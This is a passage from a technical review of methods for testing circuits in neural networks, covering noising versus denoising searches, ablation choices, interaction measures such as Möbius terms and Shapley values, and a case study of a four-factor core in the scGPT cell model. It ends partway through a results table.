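Chen and colleagues run the search once with noising and once with denoising. A connection that appears only in the noising result counts as AND, one that appears only in the denoising result counts as OR, and one that appears in both counts as ADDER. This at most doubles the computation. Trying every combination of removals would also find the OR connections but would take far longer.

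The two searches need to keep similar numbers of connections. If noising keeps many more, some weak ADDER connections appear only in the noising list and look like AND connections. Chen and colleagues therefore kept the numbers equal.

They tested the combined method on GPT-2 small with three tasks: identifying indirect objects, completing "The war lasted from 1517 to 15" with a later year, and choosing "themselves" after "Many girls insulted". They used three existing search methods: ACDC, which is greedy; EAP, which uses gradients; and Edge Pruning, which learns which connections to keep. The circuits had between 100 and 5,000 connections.

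The next table gives accuracy on the indirect-object task after removing the whole circuit. Lower accuracy is better because it means less of the mechanism remains outside the circuit.

| Search method | 100 connections, noising | 100 connections, combined | 5,000 connections, noising | 5,000 connections, combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACDC | 0.73 | 0.63 | 0.26 | 0.21 |
| EAP | 0.74 | 0.51 | 0.29 | 0.09 |
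| Edge Pruning | 0.76 | 0.66 | 0.21 | 0.11 |

EAP improved the most, as expected, since it otherwise finds no OR connections. Denoising alone did almost as well, with 0.53 and 0.13 for EAP, so most of the gain probably comes from denoising. In keep-only tests, the combined circuits did about as well as those from noising, and both did better than those from denoising alone. The combined circuits also varied less across 30 runs with different random seeds.

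ADDER connections contributed the most to the output, while AND and OR connections contributed less, in similar amounts. Chen and colleagues compared the connections with the known roles of the indirect-object heads and found that AND connections mostly joined heads with different functions. An induction head, for example, needed input from both duplicate-token and previous-token heads. OR connections nearly always joined heads with the same function, such as several induction heads feeding one S-inhibition head. The three name-mover heads added their effects at the output.

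The relative numbers of the three types are harder to interpret because they depend partly on the search method. ACDC found roughly equal numbers, while Edge Pruning found far more ADDER connections.

Chen and colleagues acknowledge that other connection types may exist, such as XOR, in which B is active when exactly one of two inputs is on. Comparing the two searches can't identify this type. Removing one input when both are on changes B, and so does restoring one when both are off, so an XOR connection would look like an ADDER. Removing both inputs would tell them apart, because with XOR, B would be off, as it was when both were on.

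Removing connections one at a time and restoring them one at a time would both miss some connections. Suppose B needs any two of three inputs. Removing one leaves two, which is still enough, and restoring one when all three are missing is not enough, so neither change affects the output.

### Faithfulness, completeness and minimality

Researchers usually grade a circuit on three properties, which correspond to necessity and sufficiency as follows:

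| Property | Question | Usual test | Corresponding claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faithfulness | Does the circuit alone behave like the model? | keep-only test | the circuit is sufficient |
| Completeness | Does the circuit include everything that matters? | removal of the whole circuit | the circuit is necessary |
| Minimality | Does the circuit contain anything it could do without? | removal of members, or simply the circuit's size | each member is necessary to the circuit |

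Wang and colleagues originally defined completeness more strictly, requiring that the circuit and the full model still match after a researcher removes any given subset of the circuit's components from both. There are too many subsets to test them all, so researchers sample some. With five sampled subsets, Chen and colleagues got a score of 1.1 ± 1.6 for ACDC circuits, which is too noisy to use. The newer test, which removes the whole circuit once, gave 1.3 ± 0.13 on a different scale.

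The newer test is steadier but asks for less. A circuit can pass it while missing half of an AND connection, because removing the other half is enough to disable B. Chen and colleagues illustrate this with a small network:

output = (A₁ and A₂) + (A₃ or A₄)

With everything on, the output is 2. Two different sets of three components are the best of their size, depending on the test:

| Set | Output with only this set on | Output with this set removed |
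|---|---|---|
| A₁, A₂, A₃ | 2 | 1 |
| A₁, A₃, A₄ | 1 | 0 |

The smallest fully faithful circuit contains every AND and ADDER input but only one input from each OR connection. The smallest circuit whose removal does the most damage contains every OR and ADDER input but only one input from each AND connection. The set A₁, A₃, A₄ is therefore necessary but insufficient for any threshold above 1 and up to 2. A researcher looking for the smallest set whose removal destroys the task would find this kind of core.

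Papers measure necessity and sufficiency in different ways. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues, 2026) reports four numbers for each circuit: the KL divergence between the circuit and the full model, the circuit's accuracy alone, the accuracy without the circuit, and the share of all connections that the circuit contains. It calls the first two faithfulness and sufficiency. The distinction is useful because a circuit can choose the right token but give it a very different probability than the full model does. The paper also cites evidence that many published circuits fail strict tests of necessity and sufficiency together.

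### The effect of the replacement value

*Optimal ablation for interpretability* (Li and Janson, 2024) describes two ways an ablation can do harm. Deletion removes information that the component carried about the input. Spoofing inserts false information, which may make the model treat the input as a different one or contradict what the remaining components carry. If resampling makes a head contribute "Alice" instead of "Mary", the model loses the right name and receives a wrong one.

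Li and Janson wanted to measure deletion with as little spoofing as possible. Their method, optimal ablation, replaces the component's output with the constant a that does the least damage:

a* = the value of a that minimises the average loss( model with the component fixed at a, intact model )

They find this constant by gradient descent, starting from the component's average output. No replacement that ignores the current input can give a lower average loss, because a random replacement amounts to a mixture of constants, and the average loss over a mixture can't be lower than the loss of the best constant in it.

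On the indirect-object task in GPT-2 small, optimal ablation of the median component did 11.1% as much damage as zero ablation, 33.0% as much as mean ablation and 17.7% as much as resampling. Most of the damage measured with the older methods was therefore avoidable without giving the model any more information about the input.

The difference was similar for whole circuits. With 1,000 connections kept, the best circuit under optimal ablation had a 62% lower loss than the best under mean ablation and an 88% lower loss than the best under resampling. The ablation method also affected how good Wang and colleagues' hand-built circuit appeared. Under optimal ablation, the best circuit of the same size had a loss only 29% lower than the hand-built one. Under the other methods, even smaller circuits had losses 84–85% lower, which would suggest that the hand-built circuit was poor.

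Optimal ablation is a lenient keep-only test because the fitted constants, like averages, can supply information that all the prompts share, such as the fact that a name comes next. A researcher who wants to know which components choose between Mary and John may accept this help, but one who wants a circuit that does the whole task should not.

The result also depends on whether components or connections are ablated. Wang and colleagues got 87% by ablating heads outside the circuit, which leaves in place some connections between circuit heads that aren't part of the circuit. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* reports that ablating connections instead raised the average to nearly 150%. The circuit then favours the right name much more strongly than the intact model does, so it matches the model less closely than 87% suggests.

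### Patching and ablation on the same circuit

Patching in a value from another prompt and setting the value to zero are different measurements even in a simple additive network. Khemais (2026), in *A Theory of Conditional Collapse under Low-Rank Weight-Space Ablations*, derives the effect of each on the score for prompt B, where the patched value comes from prompt A:

effect of patching = contribution on A − contribution on B

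effect of zero ablation = − contribution on B

Neither effect limits the other. A head that adds 5 on both prompts has no patching effect but an ablation effect of −5.

Conversely, a component can be sufficient to flip an answer without being necessary for it, even when no backup component changes its behaviour. If a positive score means "Mary" and a negative one "John", two heads might each contribute +3 on prompt A and −1 on prompt B, for totals of +6 and −2. Patching either head's value from A into B is sufficient to flip the answer, because it raises the score from −2 to +2. Neither head is necessary, because zeroing one leaves a score of +3 on A or −1 on B, which doesn't change the answer to either prompt.

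A companion paper, *Cross-Layer Interaction under Weight-Space Ablation* (Khemais, 2026), compares patching and ablation in Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, a language model with 1.5 billion parameters. For each of five pairs of names, Khemais searched the model's 336 attention heads and 28 MLP layers for up to six components whose values from a clean run restored the right answer when patched into a corrupted run. Khemais then ablated the same components by setting them to zero.

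| Names | Score recovered by patching | Gap between the patching and ablation effects | Contrast left after zero ablation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mary and John | 1.000 | 0.678 | 0.245 |
| Alice and Bob | 0.963 | 0.489 | 0.224 |
| Sarah and Tom | 0.999 | 0.546 | 0.168 |
| Anna and Mike | 1.000 | 0.852 | 0.761 |
| Lucy and Sam | 0.673 | 0.224 | 0.396 |

A recovery of 1 means that patching restored the full score. The last column shows how much of the original difference between the two prompts remained after the ablation. For Anna and Mike, patching six components restored the full score, yet 76% of the difference remained after ablating them. This circuit would therefore look excellent in a denoising test but largely dispensable in a removal test.

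The gap ranged from 0.224 to 0.852, so the two methods never agreed closely. But they differ in both the direction of the test and the replacement value, and the experiment doesn't separate the effects of these two differences. It also covers only five pairs of names in one model.

### Circuits that vary with the input

The five circuits in Qwen shared only one head. A second head appeared in four of them, and the other 16 components each appeared in at most three. The model may use a different mechanism for each pair of names, but a search can also return different circuits for a single mechanism.

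Bayat Makou and colleagues tested this with a copying task in which the model has to predict "D" after a sequence such as "A B C D … A B C". They drew the tokens from four frequency bands, from rare to common, and from a natural mixture as a control. They ran ACDC three times for each condition in each of five Pythia models (70 million to 1.4 billion parameters), which produced 75 circuits.

Removing a circuit reduced accuracy to 0% in 69 of the 75 cases and to no more than 0.44% in the rest. In the four larger models, every circuit also retained at least 80% of the model's accuracy when it ran alone. The circuits were therefore necessary by these tests, and sufficient at a threshold of 80%. But in the largest model, two circuits from different bands shared only 37% of their combined connections. Two from the same band shared 39%, so most of the variation between circuits came from the search.

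The connections that appeared in only one condition were not specialised for it. Adding them to the connections shared by all five conditions helped the other conditions 81% to 97% as much as it helped their own condition. The researchers call this "phantom specialization". To check that their tests could detect real specialisation, they trained small transformers to follow two different rules depending on a cue, and the circuits in those models did differ in function. Their method treats a connection as the same at every token position, so it could miss specialisation at particular positions.

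These circuits also show that a core can be insufficient. The connections common to all five conditions recovered 71% of the circuit's accuracy in the smallest model but only 14% in the largest. Adding connections that appeared in at least three of the five conditions closed at least 99% of the gap in every model above 70 million parameters. The core probably fails because of redundancy. Each greedy search keeps one of several interchangeable routes, and different searches keep different ones, so the intersection contains none of the routes even though the model needs at least one.

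Whether that core looked sufficient depended heavily on whether the test kept individual connections or whole components. The figures above come from keeping only the selected connections. Many studies instead keep every outgoing connection of any component that has at least one selected connection. With this looser test, the core's accuracy in the largest model rose by 85 percentage points, from 12% to nearly the level of the intact model.

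### Why the two tests are not equally severe

A keep-only test usually disturbs much more of the network than a removal test. Removing Wang and colleagues' circuit changes 26 heads, while keeping only that circuit changes the other 118. The difference is larger when the tests change connections instead of heads. In the largest Pythia model, Bayat Makou and colleagues' circuits contained on average 2.8% of the 80,581 connections, so the removal test replaced about 2,300 connections and the keep-only test replaced about 78,300.

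Each replacement can lower the score for reasons unrelated to the task. Suppose each replaced head lowered the score by 0.1% only because its new value didn't fit the rest of the network, and these losses added up. Removing 26 heads would then lower the score by 2.6%, and removing 118 would lower it by 11.8%. The actual loss could be larger because the few remaining components receive inputs that are nearly all artificial. The same problem affects a fixed readout, which is a final classifier that isn't retrained after the ablation.

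By the complement rule, the two tests differ only in how much of the network stays intact. Keeping only a small core switches off almost all of the network, while ablating that core leaves almost all of it intact. Failing the keep-only test is therefore weaker evidence than it may seem that the core lacks a specific part of the mechanism.

The choice of replacement values had a large effect on accuracy in the Pythia circuits. When Bayat Makou and colleagues replaced everything outside a circuit with values from a closely matched prompt, average accuracy in the four larger models was between 88% and 96%. With average values, accuracy across the five models was between 14% and 68%, and with zeros it fell to near chance in the larger models. ACDC had selected these circuits using matched prompts, which favored replacement with matched-prompt values. Even so, researchers using different replacement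 values could agree on which connections the circuits contain but disagree on whether they are sufficient or useless.

Comparing a core with random sets of the same size partly corrects for this problem, because both tests ablate the same amount of the network. Each of the 75 circuits did better than 100 random sets with the same number of connections. This shows that the selected connections matter, but not how much of any remaining shortfall comes from missing parts and how much from the disturbance caused by ablation.

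## Measuring every subset, and computing interactions from the results

A removal test and a keep-only test each measure v(S) for one subset S of components. In a subset sweep, a researcher picks n components and measures v(S) for all 2ⁿ ways of keeping some and ablating the others. The researcher can then look up which sets of those components are necessary, sufficient or minimal in the table of results.

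### Running a sweep

1. Choose the n components, and decide whether the rest of the network stays on or off in every run.
2. Fix the replacement values, using inputs that play no other part in the test.
3. Run the same held-out examples under all 2ⁿ settings and store the score for each task.
4. Find the best subset for each task, overall and at each size.

Aghilar and colleagues did this for ten attention heads in GPT-2 small. They took each head's average output from 30 separate sentences, then scored every subset on 30 indirect-object prompts. They repeated the sweep with five samples of prompts, and the whole job took about 21 minutes on one CPU.

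Every run has to use the same examples because interactions are differences between scores. Any unusually hard prompts then lower all the scores, and most of that effect cancels in the subtraction.

Cheaper tests cover very little of the table. Ablating ten components one at a time gives 11 of the 1,024 entries, counting the intact model, and at least nine components are on in all of them. The small network from the previous section shows what this can miss:

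output = (A₁ and A₂) + (A₃ or A₄)

Ablating one component at a time identifies A₁ and A₂ as the core, since A₃ and A₄ can replace each other. Adding single components to an empty set gives the opposite ranking, because A₃ or A₄ alone produces an output of 1 and A₁ or A₂ alone produces 0. A search that adds one component at a time would add A₃ and then stop at half the full output, because no single addition would increase it further.

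Adding components in a fixed order has the same weakness. Kendiukhov first tested the four scGPT factors cumulatively, which skipped the pair that turned out to be best for telling monocytes from macrophages.

### Splitting the table into interactions

The Möbius transform turns the table of scores into one term for each set of components. For a set T with |T| members:

m(T) = sum over every subset S of T of (−1)^(|T| − |S|) × v(S)

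For one, two and three components, this gives:

m(A) = v(A) − v(none)

m(A, B) = v(A, B) − v(A) − v(B) + v(none)

m(A, B, C) = v(A, B, C) − v(A, B) − v(A, C) − v(B, C) + v(A) + v(B) + v(C) − v(none)

Each term m(S) is what the set S achieves beyond the contributions of its smaller subsets. Adding up m(T) for every subset T of S, including the empty set, gives v(S), so the transform loses no information.

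Here are the results for two components in three simple networks, each with an intact score of 1:

| Network | v(none) | v(A) | v(B) | v(A, B) | m(A) | m(B) | m(A, B) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AND | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | +1 |
| OR | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | −1 |
| Addition | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |

In the AND network, neither component raises the score on its own, so the pair term equals the whole score. In the OR network, the single terms add up to 2 but the score is only 1, so the pair term is −1, which corrects for the overlap.

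### The sign depends on whether components are kept or removed

Many studies start from the intact model and measure damage instead. If d(M) is the drop in score after removing the set M, the pair term becomes d(A, B) − d(A) − d(B). The same three networks then give:

| Network | d(A) | d(B) | d(A, B) | Pair term |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AND | 1 | 1 | 1 | −1 |
| OR | 0 | 0 | 1 | +1 |
| Addition | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 0 |

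AND and OR have swapped signs, so the rule for reading any reported interaction is:

| Pair term | Components kept, score measured | Components removed, damage measured |
|---|---|---|
| Positive | they need each other (synergy) | they can replace each other (redundancy) |
| Negative | they can replace each other (redundancy) | they need each other (synergy) |

*The Curse of Multiple Mediators* (2026) reports ablations of early MLP layers in GPT-2 small on the war-dates task from the previous section. Ablating MLP1 lowers the logit difference by 0.374, ablating MLP2 lowers it by 0.517, and ablating both lowers it by 1.107. The pair term is 1.107 − 0.374 − 0.517 = +0.216, so the two layers partly do the same job. MLP1 and MLP3 have a negative pair term, as expected if one supplies input to the other. Gong and colleagues also define interactions from removals, so in their work too, a joint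 effect larger than the sum of the individual effects suggests a backup.

With more than two components, the two versions of the pair term need not be exact opposites, because the keep version is measured with every other component off and the removal version with every other component on. Suppose a network works when at least two of its three components, A, B and C, are on. When C is off, both A and B are required, so the keep version gives +1. When C is on, either A or B is enough, and the removal version also gives +1. Both values are correct, because the pair behaves like an AND when C is off and like an OR when C is on.

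The sign flips only for sets with an even number of members, so a three-way term that involves every component in the sweep is the same in both versions. Replacing a score with a loss, where lower is better, reverses every sign.

Interactions also depend on the scale of the score. Huang points out that once accuracy reaches its floor, further damage cannot lower it. If the intact score is 1, the floor is 0, and two independent components each contribute 0.6, removing both lowers the score by 1.0 instead of 1.2. The pair term is −0.2, which looks like synergy but is entirely due to the floor.

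### The Shapley value

Researchers often want one number per component. The Shapley value, which comes from game theory, provides one by switching the components on in every possible order and averaging what each one adds when its turn comes. For component i out of n:

φ(i) = sum over every S without i of [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S and i) − v(S) ]

Equivalently, the Shapley value divides each Möbius term equally among the components in its set. The values of all the components add up to v(all) − v(none), the network's whole gain over the floor.

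With two components, A is added first in one ordering and second in the other. In the AND network it adds 0 when first and 1 when second. In the OR network it adds 1 when first and 0 when second, and in the additive network it adds 0.5 either way. The average is 0.5 in all three, so A's Shapley value is the same whether A does nothing alone and fails a keep-only test or does the whole task alone and passes.

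Averaging can also hide a component's effects completely. If A adds 1 when B is off and subtracts 1 when B is on, A's Shapley value is zero. *Necessary, Decodable and Reversible, Yet Not Transferable* (2026) measures all 31 non-empty subsets of each selected group of five heads. It supplements Shapley-style contributions with single-head effects, the loss from leaving out each head, and the departures from additivity.

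### Why pair scores can miss or misplace an interaction

Computing only the pair terms takes much less compute than a full sweep, but it can miss interactions among three or more components. The standard example is three-way XOR, where the output is 1 if an odd number of three binary inputs are 1. Ablating an input means replacing it with a random bit. If any input is random, the output is also random and averages ½, regardless of the other two inputs. So v(S) = ½ for every subset except the full set, where the output is exactly 0 or 1.

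The single terms are ½ − ½ = 0, and the pair terms are ½ − ½ − ½ + ½ = 0. The three-way term is the correct output minus ½, so it is +½ or −½ depending on the input.

Aghilar and colleagues prove that the common pair scores give one of two kinds of result on this network. Some, such as Shapley–Taylor and Faith-SHAP, are exactly zero for every pair, so they show no interaction. Others, such as the Shapley interaction index, average a pair's interaction over the settings of the remaining components. The interaction is 0 with the third input off and ±½ with it on, so the index is ±¼. The index therefore shows an interaction, but assigns it to three separate pairs, none of which has any effect without the third input.

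They call this an exact result about one small network, not an impossibility theorem for all networks. The three-way Möbius term captures the interaction, but an analysis that stops at pairs misses it. Averaging raw outputs over many inputs can hide even the three-way term, because its positive and negative values cancel. Measuring accuracy avoids this cancellation, because accuracy rises from ½ to 1 on every input when all three components are present.

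Some interactions in trained models involve more than two components. *Mechanistic Tomography* (2026) measured interactions among three groups of heads in the indirect-object circuit. After accounting for every pair of groups, a three-way effect of 0.319 logits remained under mean ablation and 0.601 under zero ablation.

### Uniqueness, redundancy and synergy

Aghilar and colleagues replace the single number with three. They look at how much component i reduces the loss when added to a context C, meaning a set of other components that are already on:

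gain(i, C) = L(C) − L(C and i)

They then compare its smallest gain over all contexts, its gain when nothing else is on, and its largest gain:

uniqueness U = smallest gain

redundancy R = gain alone − smallest gain

synergy S = largest gain − gain alone

The three add up to the largest gain. Unlike the Shapley value, they separate the simple networks:

| Network | Gains of one component | U | R | S | Shapley value |
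|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AND | 0 alone, 1 with the other on | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |
| OR | 1 alone, 0 with the other on | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Addition | 0.5 in both cases | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 |

In the three-way XOR network each input scores (0, 0, ½), which correctly describes an input that is useful only together with other inputs. The synergy of a pair of components is defined as its strongest positive interaction in any context, and its redundancy as its strongest negative one, using the sign convention for kept components. A pair can therefore have both synergy and redundancy, as two components of the any-two-of-three network do.

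Redundancy, R, is large whenever a component does worse in some context than it does alone. This may be because another component already does the same job, or because the component actively harms performance in that context, which makes U negative. A high R with a strongly negative U could mean interference instead of duplicated work.

There is also empirical evidence that R is the least reliable of the three. Aghilar and colleagues trained small networks on eight inputs with known roles, including one redundant pair. Estimated uniqueness correlated with the true roles at 0.978 and pair synergy at 0.912, but redundancy correlated at only 0.185 for single inputs and 0.261 for pairs.

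Each score also depends on extreme values. With ten components, U is the smallest of 512 gains, so a single noisy measurement can determine it. If every loss is accurate to within ε, the error in U is at most 2ε and the error in R or S is at most 4ε. These bounds require the full table. When a researcher has measured only some contexts, the smallest gain may be missing, so the estimate of U tends to be too high.

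### The cost of a full sweep

Each additional component doubles the number of runs:

| Components | Subsets |
|---|---|
| 4 | 16 (15 non-empty) |
| 10 | 1,024 |
| 20 | about 1 million |
| 26, the indirect-object circuit | about 67 million |
| 144, all heads in GPT-2 small | about 2 × 10⁴³ |

At the speed of the ten-head sweep, measuring every subset of 20 heads would take about 15 days, and 26 heads would take more than two and a half years. No computer could measure every subset of all 144 heads. Removing each of the 10,296 pairs is feasible, but it leaves out interactions among three or more heads. The alternative is to measure a random sample of subsets and assume enough about the table to fill in the rest.

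### ProxySPEX

Butler, Agarwal and colleagues (2025), in *ProxySPEX*, make three assumptions: few interactions matter (sparsity), those that do involve few components (low degree), and a large interaction usually comes with large interactions among its subsets (hierarchy). The method has four steps:

1. Measure the score for a random sample of subsets.
2. Fit gradient-boosted trees to the results. These are many small decision trees, each of which corrects the errors of the ones before it.
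3. Convert the trees exactly into a list of interactions and keep the largest.
4. Refit the sizes of those interactions to the measured scores if this improves predictions.

The list uses Fourier coefficients instead of Möbius terms. For a pair, the Fourier coefficient is one quarter of the pair's average interaction across all on-or-off settings of the other components. A formula converts these coefficients into Möbius terms or Shapley values.

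The hierarchy assumption matters for the trees. A tree splits on one component at a time, so it easily finds a three-way interaction if one of the components already has some effect by itself. Butler and colleagues report that the trees did poorly in simulations with only five-way interactions, where the score depends on whether an odd or even number of the five components are on. Three-way XOR on the inputs is not such a case if the score is accuracy. Accuracy rises only when all three inputs are on, so the averaged pair coefficients are not zero.

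Their direct evidence for hierarchy comes from a sentiment task and an image-captioning task. For the largest interactions, more than 80% of the sets formed by dropping one member also had large interactions. These interactions were among words and image patches, so the hierarchy assumption is less well established for attention heads.

Butler and colleagues applied the method to heads in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which has 32 layers of 32 heads. They studied three groups of layers (1–3, 14–16 and 30–32), each with 96 heads. The task was 231 multiple-choice questions on US history, of which they used 120 to choose heads and 111 to test the choice. They ablated heads by setting them to zero and scaled up the remaining heads in the layer to compensate. For each group, they measured 5,000 random subsets at 1.7 seconds each, which took about two and a half hours on one GPU.

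They then used the fitted interactions to choose subsets of heads to keep, at three sizes. One baseline was LASSO, a regression that gives each head a separate effect and ignores interactions. The other took the best of 5,000 random subsets of the required size. ProxySPEX had the highest test accuracy in all nine comparisons. With 111 questions, each accuracy is uncertain by about four percentage points, so the consistent ranking is more convincing than any individual gap. Butler, Kang and colleagues (2026) later added in *Identifying interactions at scale for LLMs* that pruning in this way can raise accuracy on the task above that of the unpruned model.

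The heads in the early layers contributed largely independently. Interactions became more important in later layers, mostly between heads in the same layer. The rescaling could explain part of this, because it makes each head's output depend on how many others in its layer are on. But it applied to the early layers too, so it probably doesn't explain the whole trend.

### Random masks and sparse recovery

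A cheaper method drops interactions altogether. Bair, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models*, assume that only a few heads matter for a task and that their effects roughly add up. Each measurement ablates a random set of heads, called a mask, and the model for the result is:

score = baseline + sum of the effects of the ablated heads + noise

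Any joint effects of the heads count as noise. LASSO then finds a set of effects that fits the scores while setting most of the effects to zero. If k of N heads matter, the number of measurements needed grows only in proportion to k × log(N/k), so the method can use fewer runs than there are heads. Bair and colleagues got steadier results from balanced masks, which ablate every head about equally often.

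They compared methods on grade-school maths problems in Llama-3.1-8B, which has 1,024 heads and solves 78.5% of the problems when intact:

| Method of choosing five heads | Model evaluations | Drop in accuracy after ablating them (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Repeated search, one head at a time | 5,120 | 55.4 |
| One round of single ablations | 1,024 | 47.9 |
| Sparse recovery, balanced masks | 100 | 48.4 |

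Ablating the heads identified by sparse recovery lowered performance by an average of 40.6 points across three seeds, while ablating five random heads lowered it by about 6. The saving in evaluations is somewhat smaller than it appears in the table, because the researchers also had to choose the number of masks and how many heads each mask ablates. Running every combination of these settings that they recommend as a starting point would take 1,800 evaluations.

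The exact list of heads is less stable than the damage. With 100 masks, the method found on average only half of the top two heads from the single ablations, and with 300 masks it found two thirds.

Bair and colleagues also report that 300 masks did about as well as ProxySPEX with 500. That test measures only the damage from removing five heads, so it provides little evidence about whether interactions matter elsewhere in the table. They also gave ProxySPEX a tenth of its original number of measurements and only three layers to search.

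Which masks are measured matters as much as how many. Bair and colleagues ablated 1% to 5% of the heads at a time, so their additive model describes the nearly intact network. A keep-only test of five heads turns off more than 99% of them. In preliminary experiments, they kept only the task-specific heads and found quite poor performance, so they call these heads necessary but not sufficient. ProxySPEX mostly samples masks that keep about half the heads, since about 97% of random subsets of 96 heads keep between 38 and 58. Neither sample includes masks that keep only four or five heads, so a researcher has to measure performance in that case directly.

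Larger masks also cause more of the general damage that affects keep-only tests. *Necessary, Decodable and Reversible, Yet Not Transferable* first used 256 masks of 32 heads, then 1,024 masks of eight heads to reduce this damage.

### Choosing the best of many subsets

Chance inflates the highest score in a sweep of subsets. Suppose every subset has a true accuracy of 0.60 and a researcher measures each on 100 examples, so the standard error is about 0.05. If the errors were independent, the highest of 15 scores would average about 0.69 and the highest of 1,024 about 0.76. In practice, all subsets share the same examples, which makes their errors correlated and reduces the inflation but doesn't eliminate it.

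The remedy is to choose the subset on one set of examples and report its score on another, as Butler and colleagues did with their 120 and 111 questions. Their best-of-5,000 baseline is also a useful control because it shows how high a score luck can produce over many attempts. Bair and colleagues separated the two steps less cleanly, choosing heads on samples and reporting results on the full datasets. For their swearing task, the sample was six of the 12 prompts, so half of the test prompts had already influenced the choice of heads.

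Huang sets a stricter standard for individual heads, requiring an effect to recur on held-out data and to exceed the effects of random heads and of heads from the same layer. Five heads met this standard on the copying task, but the evidence that they were specific to that task was not robust.

Choosing the highest-scoring subset tends to inflate its score, so selection can't explain why the best subset falls short of the intact model. In Kendiukhov's sweep of the four scGPT factors, the best subset for every task still scored significantly below the intact 64-factor version. The finding that different tasks have different best subsets could more plausibly be due to chance, since two subsets with nearly equal scores could easily swap ranks on new cells.

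## The four-factor core of the scGPT cell model

scGPT is a transformer that takes in a cell's genes much as a language model takes in words, along with a value for how active each gene is. Its makers trained it on more than 33 million cells, according to UHN, the Toronto hospital network behind the work, by hiding some of the activity values and having the model predict them. *Causal Circuit Tracing Reveals Distinct Computational Architectures in Single-Cell Foundation Models* (2026) gives its size as 12 layers with eight attention heads each, and residual-stream vectors of 512 numbers.

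Kendiukhov searched those 96 heads for a record of how blood develops. All blood cells descend from stem cells, along branches that lead to types such as red cells, B cells and T cells. The test used 564,253 cells from 21 donors in Tabula Sapiens, a public atlas of human tissues. The cells covered seven branches and 34 finer stages.

### From one attention head to 64 factors

The result of the search was a small algorithm that runs without scGPT. It has three steps:

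1. Multiply the cell's activity values for 1,200 genes by a fixed matrix taken from scGPT.
2. Use an adaptor to reduce the 1,200 results to ten numbers, z. Kendiukhov trained the adaptor so that the angle between two cells' z reflects how many developmental steps separate them.
3. Use a readout, a small classifier trained separately for each task, to turn z into an answer.

Kendiukhov chose the matrix by testing how well each head's distances between new cells matched their known developmental distances. Head 5 of layer 2 (L2H5) ranked first. After a refit and a correction for donor and tissue, its correlation was 0.634. The next four heads scored between 0.610 and 0.636, so L2H5 is one of several heads that carry nearly the same information.

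An algorithm based on L2H5 alone did about as well as one that pooled heads from early, middle and late layers, with no statistically significant loss on any of eight measures. Keeping only the 64 largest factors of the L2H5 matrix shrank the file from 5.9 to 0.73 megabytes but caused significant losses on five of the eight measures. This 64-factor version is the intact model in all the ablations below, although it already performs worse than the full matrix.

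It's somewhat unclear where that matrix comes from. Kendiukhov describes it as the head's value weights, but with vectors of 512 numbers split among eight heads, those would normally form a 512-by-64 matrix. Multiplying such a matrix by others can't produce more than 64 factors, so cutting the product to 64 would lose nothing. Kendiukhov's cut did lose performance, so the 1,200-by-1,200 matrix is probably some other summary of the head, perhaps of how strongly its genes attend to one another.

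This doesn't affect the logic of the ablations, but it limits what they apply to. Kendiukhov switched off parts of the extracted algorithm, not parts of scGPT itself, and the two can differ. *Mechanistic interpretability of biological foundation models*, a February 2026 post, reports that in scGPT and a similar cell model, Geneformer, the heads whose attention best matched known gene regulation were the most dispensable.

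### Eight scores with different floors

Kendiukhov used two scores for each of four tasks: identifying a cell's branch, identifying its stage, distinguishing CD4 from CD8 T cells, and distinguishing monocytes from macrophages, the larger cells that monocytes become in tissue.

Balanced accuracy applies to all four tasks. It is the share of cells classified correctly in each class, averaged over the K classes:

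balanced accuracy = (1/K) × sum over classes of (correct cells in the class / all cells in the class)

A common cell type therefore counts no more than a rare one. Guessing among K classes scores 1/K on average, which is 0.143 for seven branches, 0.029 for 34 stages and 0.5 for two cell types. The score for stages is slightly higher if the test donors lack some of them.

The other score for the two-way tasks is AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the chance that a randomly chosen macrophage gets a higher "macrophage" score than a randomly chosen monocyte. It is 1 for a perfect ranking, 0.5 for guessing and 0 for a perfectly reversed ranking. The other score for branches and stages is macro-F1, which also penalises false labels and has no fixed chance level.

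Because of these floors, a score divided by the intact score can be misleading. A useless readout with an AUROC of 0.5 would retain 53% of an intact 0.951. A fairer measure is the share of the gain over chance:

recovery = [v(S) − chance] / [v(all) − chance]

Chance here is also v(none), the score with every factor off. The matrix then outputs zeros for every cell, so all cells get the same z and the same answer, which gives an AUROC of exactly 0.5 and a balanced accuracy of 1/K.

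### Removing the factors one at a time

Kendiukhov set one factor at a time to zero and left the adaptor and readout unchanged. The tests used 12 splits of the data, each with its own held-out donors. A factor's impact is the sum of the drops in all eight scores. The roles in the table are based partly on which scores fell and partly on the genes with the largest weights in each factor.

| Factor | Summed drop | Suggested role |
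|---|---|---|
| f01 | 0.430 | separates branches; monocyte and macrophage genes |
| f00 | 0.280 | orders stages; granulocytes against T and NK cells |
| f02 | 0.254 | B cells against T and NK cells |
| f03 | 0.241 | monocytes and macrophages against granulocytes |

The four drops add up to 1.205, which is 66.2% of the total for all 64 factors. The total is therefore about 1.82, and the other 60 factors account for about 0.615, an average of about 0.01 each.

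The effects are modest. Removing even f01 lowers the eight scores by only 0.054 on average, so no single removal comes close to ruining the algorithm. Kendiukhov calls the four factors necessary in the sense that removing any one of them hurts performance. He reports no run with all four removed together, leaving only the other 60 on. If their effects added, removing all four would lower the scores by about 0.15 on average, which might or might not count as breaking a task.

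These four factors may also stand out simply because they are large. If Kendiukhov numbered the factors by size, f00 to f03 are the four largest pieces of the matrix. Zeroing a large piece moves a cell's z further than zeroing a small one, so it would tend to do more damage whether or not the piece is especially informative about blood.

### Keeping only the four

With the other 60 factors turned off, all eight scores were significantly lower than the intact model's after correction for the number of tests. The table gives the four scores that Kendiukhov reports in full, with recovery calculated using the formula above.

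| Score | Intact | Four factors only | Chance | Recovery |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Branch balanced accuracy | 0.820 | 0.572 | 0.143 | 63% |
| Stage balanced accuracy | 0.435 | 0.191 | 0.029 | 40% |
| CD4/CD8 AUROC | 0.846 | 0.699 | 0.5 | 58% |
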